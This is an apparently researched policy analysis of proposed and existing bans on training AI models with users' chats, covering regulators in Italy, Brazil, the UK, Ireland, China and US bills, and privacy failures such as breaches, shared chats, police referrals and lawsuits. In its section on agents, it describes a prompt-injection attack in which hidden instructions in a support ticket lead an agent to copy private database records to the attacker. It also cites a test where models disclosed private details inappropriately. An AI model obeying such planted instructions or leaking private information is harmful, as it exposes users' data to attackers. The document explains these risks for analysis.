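OpenAI blocked access from Italy. If it had ignored the order, it would have risked a GDPR fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. In April the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, said it would lift the restriction only after OpenAI explained how it used data, relied on consent or legitimate interest for training, let users and non-users object, and asked people's age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a form for objecting to training and a setting that turned off chat history and kept new chats out of training.

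Italians lost the service for about four weeks, and when it returned they could opt out of training. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a public information campaign, and OpenAI challenged the decision in court. The episode suggests that a regulator can get results quickly by threatening a company's access to a market. It provides little evidence about the effects of a training ban, because the order covered every use of personal data and ended before OpenAI had to run a service for Italians without training on their chats.

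On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend the part of its new privacy policy that allowed it to train generative AI on personal data from its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. The ANPD set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day of non-compliance. It was concerned that Meta lacked a proper legal basis, had explained the change poorly, had made it too difficult to object, and would use children's data without enough protection.

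Meta planned to train on posts and photographs that people had shared publicly, so most of this was not user data in the sense of what people type into a chatbot. The company withdrew some of its generative AI features from Brazil in July. On 30 August the ANPD lifted the suspension after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and open it to people without accounts. This left adults with an opt-out, as in Italy. Meta also agreed not to train on data from the accounts of under-18s until the authority had finished examining the case.

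### Pauses in the United Kingdom

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has relied on persuasion. According to its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), its work with companies led to changes in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Some changes improved transparency and security, and others paused data processing until an organization could meet its legal obligations. The ICO estimates that 18 million people in the UK use AI and presents them all as beneficiaries. It doesn't specify which company made which changes.

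Two of the companies made only temporary pauses in Britain. Meta paused its plan to train on British users' posts in June 2024 after the ICO raised concerns, then revived it that September for adults' public posts, with a simpler way to object. LinkedIn suspended training on British members' data in September 2024 and resumed it in November 2025, with the setting on by default.

The ICO's best-known public intervention with Microsoft concerned Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots. In May 2024 the regulator asked Microsoft what safeguards it had in place, and the company then made the feature opt-in. The dispute was about storing people's activity rather than training AI on it.

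These pauses had no exceptions or penalties because they were voluntary. They delayed training and got people better notices, and training went ahead once the companies had satisfied the regulator's concerns.

### Ireland and private messages

The newest restriction is also one of the strictest. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead GDPR supervisor for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) reports that several companies had planned to train models on data from private message services, collected when users connected an agent or a similar tool to their email or direct messages. After weeks of talks, the companies gave "clear commitments" not to do this.

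The commission's reasons are close to the argument about people who cannot consent. An agent with access to a mailbox can read some of its owner's most private information, as well as messages from people who probably don't know that the agent exists or that a company might use their words. The commission calls training on such messages a serious intrusion for both users and non-users, and considers it incompatible with the GDPR. It mentions no exception for a mailbox owner who agrees.

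The commission took a more conditional position on special category data, such as health records in an app that an agent can open. Companies may train on it only in full compliance with the GDPR. Several have committed not to use it, but talks are continuing. The difference supports the argument about policing, because the commission could ask for a yes or no on private messages but still has to work out with each company what compliance requires for health data.

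The commitments do not stop agents from reading, storing or acting on messages, and they do not cover what people type into a chatbot. For training more generally, the commission reminds people of their right to opt out. It doesn't name the companies, so users can't tell whether theirs is among them, and outsiders can't hold a particular company to its promise. There is no evidence about compliance yet, but the commission intends to check it and threatens further action if necessary, which under the GDPR can include an order or a fine.

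### China's rule for companion chatbots

China has a binding rule on training with conversations, but it allows training with consent and is much narrower than the version its regulators first proposed. The Cyberspace Administration of China released that draft for comment on 27 December 2025. It covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Article 15 would have barred their providers from training on "user interaction data" or users' sensitive personal information, unless the user gave separate consent or another law provided otherwise. The Chinese text lists the two kinds of data side by side, so the rule would have covered every conversation, sensitive or not.

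Five government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The training rule, now in Article 16, covers only interaction data that is itself sensitive personal information, according to the complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The exceptions for separate consent and for other laws remain.

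If a user tells a companion app about a quarrel with a colleague and then mentions taking antidepressants, the draft rule would have required separate consent before the provider trained on either message. The final rule clearly protects the message about medication, because health information is sensitive under China's Personal Information Protection Law, but it probably doesn't protect the one about the quarrel. A provider that wants to train on non-sensitive messages without asking must therefore sort conversations by sensitivity, which means analysing them more closely.

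After the change, Article 16 adds little to existing law on training. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, already required separate consent for processing sensitive information. The draft would have extended that protection to everything people tell a companion chatbot. The final rule still covers most of what children under 14 reveal, because the 2021 law treats all their personal information as sensitive. Article 17 of the measures also requires a parent's consent before a provider processes that information.

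The regulators also narrowed the range of services covered. The draft applied to any emotional interaction with a simulated personality, but the final measures require the interaction to be continuous. They expressly exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research when these don't involve continuing emotional interaction. AI companions are covered and office assistants are not, but a general chatbot that some people use for company is harder to classify. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to reach providers based outside China.

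Some lawyers read the training rule more broadly. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise that using data to train companion models requires separate consent, and that the industry's usual opt-out may have to change. Their summary omits the limit to sensitive data, so it fits the draft better than the final article. The advice may still be sensible, since a company that asks everyone for consent doesn't have to separate sensitive conversations from the rest.

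Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, recommends the same practice in Legal Daily's *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), an interview about companion robots. He argues that companies should give users a separate, prominent notice about training and obtain their consent to it, instead of relying on general terms. He also argues that users cannot claim ownership of model parameters that a company has lawfully produced.

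The final measures add fines, which the draft lacked. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can issue a warning and order a correction. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can stop the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000, according to Latham & Watkins). The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan when a violation harms someone's life or health. These are small sums for a large company, but training on sensitive data without consent would also break the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Zhang adds that in a dispute over personal information, the company has to prove it was not at fault, which considerably helps users who cannot see how it trains its models.

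Companies have had less than five months to adapt. Jiemian's *给AI玩具拟人化互动划红线，业内期待在实践中强化可行性* (2026), a news report published two days after the measures took effect, found that most AI toys for minors on the Chinese market did not yet meet them. The report covered the measures as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the toys' makers trained on children's conversations. Officials will have some way to find out, because a provider with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit a safety assessment that covers its handling of training data.

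### Two American bills

In the United States, members of Congress have proposed two training bans for children, but both are still bills. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced the People-First Chatbot Act on 9 July 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wrote the model bill behind it with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, according to an EPIC press release (2026).

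The bill applies to anyone who creates, distributes or offers a chatbot to the public, but exempts programs that can discuss only one specified purpose. It protects the whole chat log (what users type or upload and what the chatbot replies) and other personal data. A provider may not train on this material if it knows, or should know from the circumstances, that the user is under 18. For adults, it must first get consent through a standalone request, and it may not charge people more or give them worse service for refusing.

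The bill defines training as using what users provide to adjust or modify a model. The definition excludes testing for risks of harm to users, any adjustment that addresses those risks, and anything the law requires. A company could therefore use a teenager's conversation about suicide to correct a dangerous reply, but not to make the chatbot more pleasant to talk to. These exceptions address a serious objection to a complete ban, that developers sometimes need to learn from conversations that went wrong. They also make it easier for a provider to describe ordinary improvements as safety work.

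Other provisions of the bill cover matters that a training ban would not. Providers could not sell chats or use them to target advertisements, and would have to delete them on request. Government bodies would need a warrant to obtain them. Providers also could not tell users that their chats are confidential, which implies that the bill's other protections would not make them so.

The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and injured individuals could all enforce the bill. For a breach of the training rules, an individual could recover actual damages or up to $10,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could multiply the award by up to five if the breach was deliberate. If courts treated each child as one violation, 100,000 successful claims could cost a provider $1 billion before any increase. Such damages are a far stronger deterrent than the fines in China's measures,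 provided families can discover the training.

Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act covers only minors, but restricts more of what a company may do with their data. Companies could not train a chatbot on minors' personal data or use that data to profile them. They could use what minors type only to reply to them or to address safety issues in the chatbot. This rule would stop much of the product analysis and human reading that a ban on training alone would permit. As in the House bill, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could enforce it.

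State laws on companion chatbots have mostly addressed other dangers. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, outlines the California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind minors to take breaks, limit sexual content for them and maintain a suicide-prevention protocol. None of these duties restricts training. The People-First Chatbot Act would leave state laws in place if they protect users at least as well, so a state could forbid training on adults' chats too.

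### Bans, consent rules and temporary orders

Only two of the measures that aren't awaiting a vote, the Irish commitments and Meta's undertaking on Brazilian minors, rule out training even if the user consents. Both cover limited data, and neither is a statute. The table lists the People-First Chatbot Act twice because it would ban training on minors' chats but require consent for training on adults' chats.

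| Kind of rule | Where | What it covers | Exceptions | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Ireland, December 2026 | Several unnamed companies' training on private messages | None stated | Further action under the GDPR | Companies' commitments to the regulator |
| Ban | US, People-First Chatbot Act | Training on the chats and personal data of under-18s | Safety testing and fixes; legal duties | Up to $10,000 per violation or actual damages; up to five times more if deliberate | Bill |
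| Ban | US, Youth AI Privacy Act | Training on minors' personal data; most other reuse of what they type | Replies and safety issues | Enforcement by federal, state and private plaintiffs | Bill |
| Consent rule | China, Article 16 | Companion services' training on sensitive interaction data | Separate consent; other laws | Fines under the measures or other laws | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| Consent rule | US, People-First Chatbot Act | Training on adults' chats and personal data | Consent; safety testing and fixes; legal duties | Same as for minors | Bill |
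| Temporary order | Italy, March 2023 | All of OpenAI's processing of personal data from people in Italy | None | GDPR fines | Ended in April 2023 with an opt-out |
| Temporary order | Brazil, July 2024 | Meta's training of generative AI on personal data from its platforms | None | 50,000 reais a day | Ended in August 2024 with an opt-out; minors' accounts stayed out of training pending a final decision |
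| Voluntary pause | UK, from 2024 | Meta's and LinkedIn's training on British users' data | None | None | Both companies resumed with an opt-out |

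## Privacy failures that do not depend on training

A training ban restricts only one use of the conversations a provider receives. In most of the privacy failures made public between 2023 and 2026, outsiders obtained stored chats or used a chatbot to find information about someone, and it made no difference whether a model had been trained on the chats.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have neglected these failures by concentrating on memorization. Mireshghallah and Li collected papers published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and security. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pick out 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and sort them by the kind of incident they could help explain or prevent. Leaks of training data accounted for 48.4%, and exposure of chats at the provider for 43.6%. Only 5.8% concerned models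 that infer personal facts, 2.0% leaks through AI agents, and 0.2% the gathering of scattered public information about one person.

The imbalance is real, but these figures exaggerate it somewhat. The training-leak group includes work on stealing models, which is mainly a commercial problem, and the period begins years before ChatGPT. The selection also leaves out law journals and conferences on human-computer interaction, where people study consent and surveillance. Mireshghallah and Li also did not count how often each kind of incident happens. They are more convincing about the 43.6%, because much of that research develops ways to hide text from the provider's servers, such as computing on encrypted data, that are often too slow or inconvenient for popular services to adopt.

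Mireshghallah and Li consider word-for-word leaks of pre-training text an overrated danger, particularly for passages that appear fewer than four times. They take memorization during fine-tuning more seriously because developers train on a small dataset repeatedly, and they cite research in which fine-tuning raised memorization from at most 5% to between 60% and 75%. If providers use chats mainly for fine-tuning, as OpenAI's wording suggests, a ban would remove the memorization risk that worries Mireshghallah and Li most.

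For the other kinds of incident, the effect of a ban depends on why the provider had the data. A ban would have prevented an incident that happened during training work. It would have made an incident smaller if the provider was keeping extra conversations for training, and it would have changed nothing if the provider would have had the same conversations anyway.

### Software faults and open databases

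The ChatGPT fault of 20 March 2023, which helped bring about Italy's order, began in open-source software. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that ChatGPT kept account information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and reached it through a shared pool of connections. Each request and its reply travelled on the same connection. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive another person's data. At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

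A fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new chat. Over nine hours, it may also have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active at the time, including their names, addresses and the last four digits of their cards. OpenAI believes that very few people saw someone else's details, because they would have had to open a particular email or account page during those hours. A training ban would not have prevented this, because the service needs chat titles and billing details to show users their own accounts, and the fault sent them to the wrong people.

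Companies that leave a database open can expose much more. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could access and control. According to Mireshghallah and Li, it held more than a million lines of logs, including chat history and secret keys. They also report that a February 2025 breach at OmniGPT, a service that offers several companies' models, compromised more than 34 million messages and 30,000 accounts.

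An even larger exposure followed in early 2026 at Chat & Ask AI, another app that passes messages to other companies' models. Because the app's database was misconfigured, a security researcher could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, Fox News reported. He checked the scale on a sample of about 60,000 users. The database contained complete chat histories with the time of each conversation.

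Companies keep logs to run and repair their services, and the secret keys and technical details in DeepSeek's database suggest that its logs were of this kind. DeepSeek also reserves the right to train on chats, so it may have kept some of them for that purpose. Chatbot apps keep histories so that people can return to them. A ban on training would probably have left about as much data in all three databases.

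### Conversations that users shared

Several chatbots have a share button that turns a conversation into a web page, so the user can send a friend the link. Search engines can find the page unless the provider blocks them. In 2025, Grok's share button made more than 370,000 conversations searchable, as Mireshghallah and Li recount, and shared ChatGPT conversations also appeared in Google results.

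Soon afterwards, a security researcher found more than 143,000 conversations with Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT and other chatbots on Archive.org, which saves copies of web pages, according to Obsidian Security's *143,000 Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT Chats Publicly Accessible. Were You Exposed?* (2025). These copies can outlast the originals, so a provider that takes down a shared page doesn't necessarily remove the conversation from the web.

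The shared conversation pages existed because users had asked for a link, so a training ban would have made no difference. A clearer warning next to the share button might have helped, and so would a standing instruction telling search engines to skip shared pages. Once a conversation is public, other developers can also scrape it for training.

### Human reviewers and reports to the police

Of these causes, a ban would affect human review most. If OpenAI could not train on chats, it would lose its main reason to pay people to read prompts for Project Lily, although it might still want them to read some for ordinary product research.

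Under a training ban, people would still read chats to catch misuse, and this can have more serious consequences for the user. OpenAI's software flags chats for human reviewers, who report a user to the authorities if they see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*).

In May 2026, the FBI told police in Palm Beach County, Florida, that OpenAI had contacted it about a user named Darren Zhou. According to a police affidavit, he had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. Police identified her and learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty in August, and the court sentenced him to eight years of probation.

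OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). In the whole first half of the year, it received 146 government requests for the content of users' chats, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Police may therefore now learn about more conversations from the company than they request themselves. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier number for comparison, and the total doesn't show how many referrals concerned real threats.

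Whether a referral is a privacy failure depends on whether the reviewer was right. Few people would object to the referral about Zhou. OpenAI banned the account of the alleged perpetrator of the February 2026 mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not report the conversations to Canadian authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and send police to someone who was writing fiction or venting. A training ban would affect neither kind of mistake, because providers would still scan and read conversations for safety.

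### Lawsuits and government demands

In June 2026, Christakis published the second part of his study, on how conversations leave the provider's control through police referrals, government demands, lawsuits and security breaches. His main finding is that the features that make a chatbot useful, such as memory, saved history and connected tools, also create a record that outsiders can search for, demand or steal. The law treats this record as an ordinary document, so someone who describes symptoms to a chatbot lacks the legal protections they would have with a doctor. Christakis writes mainly about law in the US, where most of the leading cases are, and recommends refining the existing rules rather than replacing them.

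The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training on its articles. On 13 May 2025, the court ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data", according to OpenAI's objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025). The order applied to chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. OpenAI argued that the order disregarded the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users.

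OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. Its article *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) states that the company still holds a limited set of data from April to September 2025, which is stored separately and which only a small legal and security team can access. This set excludes conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

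The publishers also wanted to read conversations, to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their journalism. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, which the company had picked at random from those dated December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had proposed to search for the chats that involved the publishers' work and produce only those. Judge Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

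In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That brought the total to 108 million conversations, almost all of them by people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI has to remove identifying details first, but whatever else people revealed about themselves in their chats will remain.

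A ban on training with user data would not have prevented the publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI, which is about training on newspaper articles. It would also hardly have reduced the logs, because OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until users delete them, whatever their training setting. The exception might be a few deleted conversations that survived only as copies for training. The case also shows why a company may hesitate to delete more. In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", as a lawyer put it in ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

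Most people are more likely to lose control of their chats in a dispute of their own. Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs, and the true number is probably higher, because police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect. When a teenager sued social media companies over addiction, the companies' lawyers put his private ChatGPT conversations into the public record. In a Michigan case, a tyre salesman had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, and his former employer used the conversation to accuse him of tampering with evidence.

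Many of these chats came from the user's own phone or computer. In Missouri, a student let police search his phone, and they found he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had damaged cars in a campus car park. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the reporters that most people agree to such searches. A training ban wouldn't protect these users, and neither would a rule on what the provider stores if the conversation is still in the app on their phone.

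Requests to the provider for user data are also becoming more common. OpenAI (2026) publishes instructions for lawyers who want a user's data for a civil case, and promises to notify the user first where the law allows. Government requests are still few but rising fast. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 13 government requests for the content of chats and disclosed data from 17 accounts. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 and disclosed data from 84 accounts. In the first half of 2026, it received 146, about 11 times as many as in the second half of 2024. Between those two periods, requests for other account data rose from 57 to 620.

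An agency can also ask a provider to keep a suspect's data while it seeks a warrant. Anthropic explains that US law lets agencies request preservation for 90 days, and that a request does not by itself require the company to disclose anything. Christakis notes that users can't get around such requests by deleting chats or using temporary ones. IAPP's *The Battle Over Your Chatbot Logs*, the outline of a conference session on Christakis's findings, also lists the risk to Europeans from section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies.

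US courts have not recognized any special privilege for conversations with AI. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use Claude conversations in which Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, had asked about his defence. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult it. According to Christakis, the ruling in another case, *Warner*, conflicts with this one on whether using an AI tool to prepare for a lawsuit forfeits the protection that normally covers such preparation. The government is still seeking access to AI conversations, and *United States v. Kim*, a 2026 case cited in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, concerns a warrant to OpenAI for a defendant's prompts.

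Police can also start with a prompt and ask who typed it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) analysed a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify whoever had entered a particular prompt and received two long replies. Investigators already had considerable evidence that this user was connected to websites with child sexual abuse material, so the warrant was narrow and unlikely to identify the wrong person. Police could seek a broader warrant for everyone who had typed a certain phrase, as they have already done with search engines. Stanford CIS (2026) later cautioned against reading too much into the legal wording of such a warrant, since an agent may have reused a template written for email and cloud storage.

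A company can't answer such a demand if it doesn't hold the data in searchable form. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of location data. For years, police asked Google to identify every phone near a crime scene. The searches ended when Google changed its systems so that it could hardly look up this information. A training ban would not change what AI providers can look up in their chat logs.

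### Advertising and profiles

A provider can use a conversation to target ads without letting anyone outside the company see it. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, limiting them to logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. Christakis notes that if a user has left both ad personalization and memory on, the system also uses past chats and saved memories to choose the ads. According to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*, Microsoft announced a similar Copilot feature in October 2024 that bases sponsored content on the whole session instead of only the latest prompt.

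Suppose a user tells ChatGPT in May that she is getting divorced, and in June asks for help with a budget. With memory on, the service could use the earlier chat to choose an ad for a law firm. This would only require looking up stored text, so no model's weights would change and a ban on training would not apply. If the company also trained an ad-selection model on which ads people clicked, a broadly worded ban might cover that step. All five providers that Christakis studied promise not to sell user data. He considers these promises genuine, but they don't prevent a provider from using conversations in its own advertising business.

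### Facts the user never stated

People reveal more than they intend because one fact often implies another. If someone asks how to keep insulin cold on a flight, a model can guess that the person or a travelling companion has diabetes. Mireshghallah and Li cite research from 2024 in which language models inferred people's location, occupation and ethnicity from ordinary text. Specialists had to build earlier programs that inferred such facts, but now anyone can ask a chatbot to do it.

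In April 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models discovered that the models could often identify where a photograph was taken, even if it showed a dimly lit bar or an unremarkable street corner. Models that search the web can also find personal details. In an example from Mireshghallah and Li, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to security questions, so this could help someone break into an account.

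Models learn to make these inferences from books, websites and photographs, and the person harmed may never have used a chatbot. A ban on training with user data would therefore not prevent this harm. The profiling ban in Senator Markey's bill would stop a company from drawing such conclusions about its own young users, but it would not stop a stranger from using a model to infer the same things from a photograph.

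### Agents that read other people's messages

In July 2025, a Google update let Gemini connect to Phone, Messages and WhatsApp on a user's device "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off" (quoted in Mireshghallah and Li). That setting, now called "Keep Activity", also controlled whether Google trained on Gemini chats, so turning off training this way did not stop Gemini from connecting to the user's messaging apps.

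Agents become dangerous when they can read private data, receive text from strangers and send information out. Mireshghallah and Li take this combination from the software developer Simon Willison and illustrate it with an attack that the security company General Analysis described in 2025, on a database at the hosting service Supabase. The attacker writes a support ticket that contains hidden instructions. When a developer has an agent go through the tickets, the agent follows the attacker's instructions because it receives its orders and the tickets as one stream of text. It has full access to the database, so it copies private records into the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

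Even without an attacker, a model may reveal something that a tactful person would keep private. In a 2023 test of whether models keep information to the setting in which someone shared it, GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private details 39% of the time, and the version of ChatGPT then in use did so 57% of the time. Both models are long out of date, but today's agents have access to far more personal information.

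Training played no part in any of this, so commitments like the Irish ones on private messages would not have prevented it.

### The incidents compared

The table shows the effect of a rule that forbids training on any user data. It probably overstates the share of failures unrelated to training, because a security researcher can find an open database in an afternoon, while a leak of a memorized chat would be very hard to recognize.

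| Cause | Incident | Scale | Effect of a training ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | ChatGPT, March 2023 | Payment details of 1.2% of active Plus subscribers, possibly visible to others | None |
| Open database | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Over 1 million lines of logs | Probably none |
| Breach | OmniGPT, February 2025 | Over 34 million messages | Probably none |
| Open database | Chat & Ask AI, early 2026 | About 300 million messages | Probably none |
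| Shared chats | Grok, 2025 | Over 370,000 conversations | None |
| Shared chats | Archive.org, 2025 | Over 143,000 conversations | None |
| Human review | OpenAI's Project Lily, 2026 | Reportedly hundreds of paid readers | Largely prevented |
| Referral to police | OpenAI, July to September 2026 | Over 200 referrals | None |
| Lawsuit | Order to preserve ChatGPT logs, May to September 2025 | Consumer, Team and most API accounts | None |
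| Lawsuit | Orders to produce ChatGPT logs, 2025 to 2026 | 108 million conversations | None, or a slight reduction |
| Government demands | OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 146 requests for chat content | None while OpenAI keeps chats for users' own history |
| Advertising | ChatGPT, from February 2026 | US adults on the Free and Go plans | None, unless the ban covers ad-selection models |
| Inference | Locations of photographs, April 2025 | No count | None |
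| Agents | Attack through Supabase, 2025 | A whole database | None |

Reviewers reading chats to improve models is the only privacy problem that a training ban would clearly have prevented. It happened on a large scale and matters to the people affected, but it is one problem among many.

### What happened to business customers

Because business contracts exclude training by default, the 2025 preservation order provides a useful comparison. OpenAI listed the accounts it affected by type:

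| Type of OpenAI account | Training by default | Covered by the order |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| Team (now Business) | No | Yes |
| API on ordinary terms | No | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | No | No |
| Enterprise and Edu | No | No |

OpenAI had promised not to train on Team and API customers' data by default, but the court order still required it to keep chats they had deleted. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. The court clarified on 27 May that the order did not cover Enterprise customers. Consumers who had switched training off were not exempt.

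Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the first 20 million chats OpenAI had to hand over included none from business accounts. That protection came with the type of account. OpenAI's list of exemptions did not include consumers who had opted out of training, who in that respect are most like ordinary users under a ban.

The breaches at OmniGPT and Chat & Ask AI also didn't depend on training. Apps like these use large companies' models through an API, and OpenAI, for one, doesn't train on API traffic by default. But the app also keeps its own copy of every conversation, and outsiders reached that copy. Developers can also give up the no-training default. OpenAI has offered them free daily use of its models if they share their traffic with it, and an app's users usually can't tell whether its developer has accepted. The Supabase attack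 also targeted a business's own data.

Business customers don't see ads, and reviewers don't read their chats to improve models. The lack of ads has little to do with training, because Plus subscribers don't see ads either, and OpenAI trains on their chats unless they opt out. Only the limit on reviewers seems to come from not training on the chats. Nobody has published breach rates for business and consumer accounts, so comparing them shows which failures can happen without training, but not whether those failures are rarer without it.

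### Whether ending training shortens retention

Anthropic provides the best evidence that a ban would shorten storage. It keeps chats on its internal systems for up to five years with training on and up to 30 days with training off, not counting the history visible in the account. Someone who has one chat a day would have about 1,800 chats on those systems after five years with training on, compared with about 30 with training off. A thief who broke into those systems would find far less if training had never been allowed.

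A ban would help most against theft of stored chats and searches of them for particular words. It would probably make little difference to police requests for a named person's chats, because Anthropic removes account details from the copies it keeps for five years. It would mainly benefit people who never change their settings or clear their history, since deleting a chat already prevents it from being kept for five years.

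A training ban would not eliminate safety records, because Anthropic keeps flagged chats and their scores for years whichever training setting the user has chosen. Legal holds also override either setting. A promise not to train on customer data does not prevent new retention rules, as Anthropic's business customers found in June 2026.

Until April 2024, OpenAI used a single control for training and chat storage, so users who refused training also lost their chat history. OpenAI then separated the two. Users can now refuse training and keep their history, but OpenAI also keeps it until they delete it. Christakis recommends the same separation for every provider, with a retention period that doesn't depend on the training choice.

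His recommendation would make storage easier to understand, but ending training would then no longer shorten it. Under a ban, users would still want their old chats, safety staff would still want to trace misuse, and lawyers would still worry about deleting evidence. Since 2026, personalized advertising has given OpenAI another reason to keep conversations. At Anthropic, a ban would probably shorten storage for ordinary chats if the company kept its present rules, but a ban would not require it to keep those rules.

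## What a ban leaves open: definitions and substitute data

A provider can fully comply with a training ban and still learn a lot from its users' conversations. How much it learns depends on how the ban defines training and what other data the provider can use instead.

### Eight uses of one conversation

Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot that she has just learned she has epilepsy. She gives her name and mentions that she teaches physics at the only secondary school on a small island and coaches the girls' rowing team, which won a regional title last month. She asks how to tell the head teacher. The chatbot suggests wording that mentions the diagnosis, and she clicks the thumbs-up button.

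The provider could use this conversation in at least eight ways. The table applies two rules to each use: the People-First Chatbot Act, which is still a bill, and Article 16 of China's measures on companion chatbots, in force since July 2026. The teacher is an adult who has not agreed to training. Both rules would allow training on her conversation if she agreed, so "covered" means the provider would need her agreement first.

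| Use | What the provider does | People-First Chatbot Act | China's Article 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Adds the conversation to the mass of text a new model learns from | Covered | Covered for the diagnosis only |
| Fine-tuning | Uses it as an example of a good reply | Covered | Covered for the diagnosis only |
| Training on ratings | Adjusts the model to favour replies like the one she liked | Covered if her message goes with the rating | Covered if the diagnosis goes with the rating |
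| Safety classifiers | Trains a program to recognize users in distress | Probably not covered | Covered for the diagnosis only |
| Test sets | Checks how well a new model answers her question | Not covered | Not covered |
| Aggregate statistics | Counts how many users ask about illness at work | Not covered | Not covered |
| Personal memory | Saves a note about her for later chats | Not training, but another clause may require consent | Not covered |
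| Synthetic data | Has a model write a similar fictional chat and trains on that | Unclear, probably covered | Unclear, probably not covered if nobody could recognize her |

Courts have had little or no chance to interpret either text, so the less certain entries rest on the wording alone.

The bill's definition of training depends on input data, meaning whatever a user gives a chatbot, and covers both pre-training and fine-tuning. The Chinese measures don't define training, but in City-Yuwa's translation, Article 11 mentions both stages in its rules on training data, so Article 16 almost certainly covers them too. Article 16 protects only sensitive information, so a provider could delete the teacher's diagnosis and train on the rest.

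The chatbot's replies are a weak point in the bill. The reply to the teacher mentions her epilepsy, but it isn't input data because the chatbot wrote it. A provider that trained only on replies could argue that this is not training as the bill defines it, even though the bill protects the whole chat log. The argument fails for ordinary fine-tuning, because the model receives the user's question along with the reply. It is stronger if the provider adds only the replies to its pre-training text.

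The two rules differ most on safety classifiers. The bill defines a model as the system underlying a chatbot, so a separate program that only scans messages may not qualify. Even if it does, the bill's exemption for fixing risks of harm to users would cover a program that looks for suicidal users, but it is unclear whether it would cover one that looks for fraudsters, who harm other people.

Article 13 requires companion services to notice when users are in extreme distress and to respond. Read literally, Article 16 forbids them to train the program that does this on messages about mental illness unless the users have given separate consent, and it has no safety exemption. The exception for other laws probably doesn't help, because Article 13 is part of a ministerial order, which ranks below a law or a State Council regulation.

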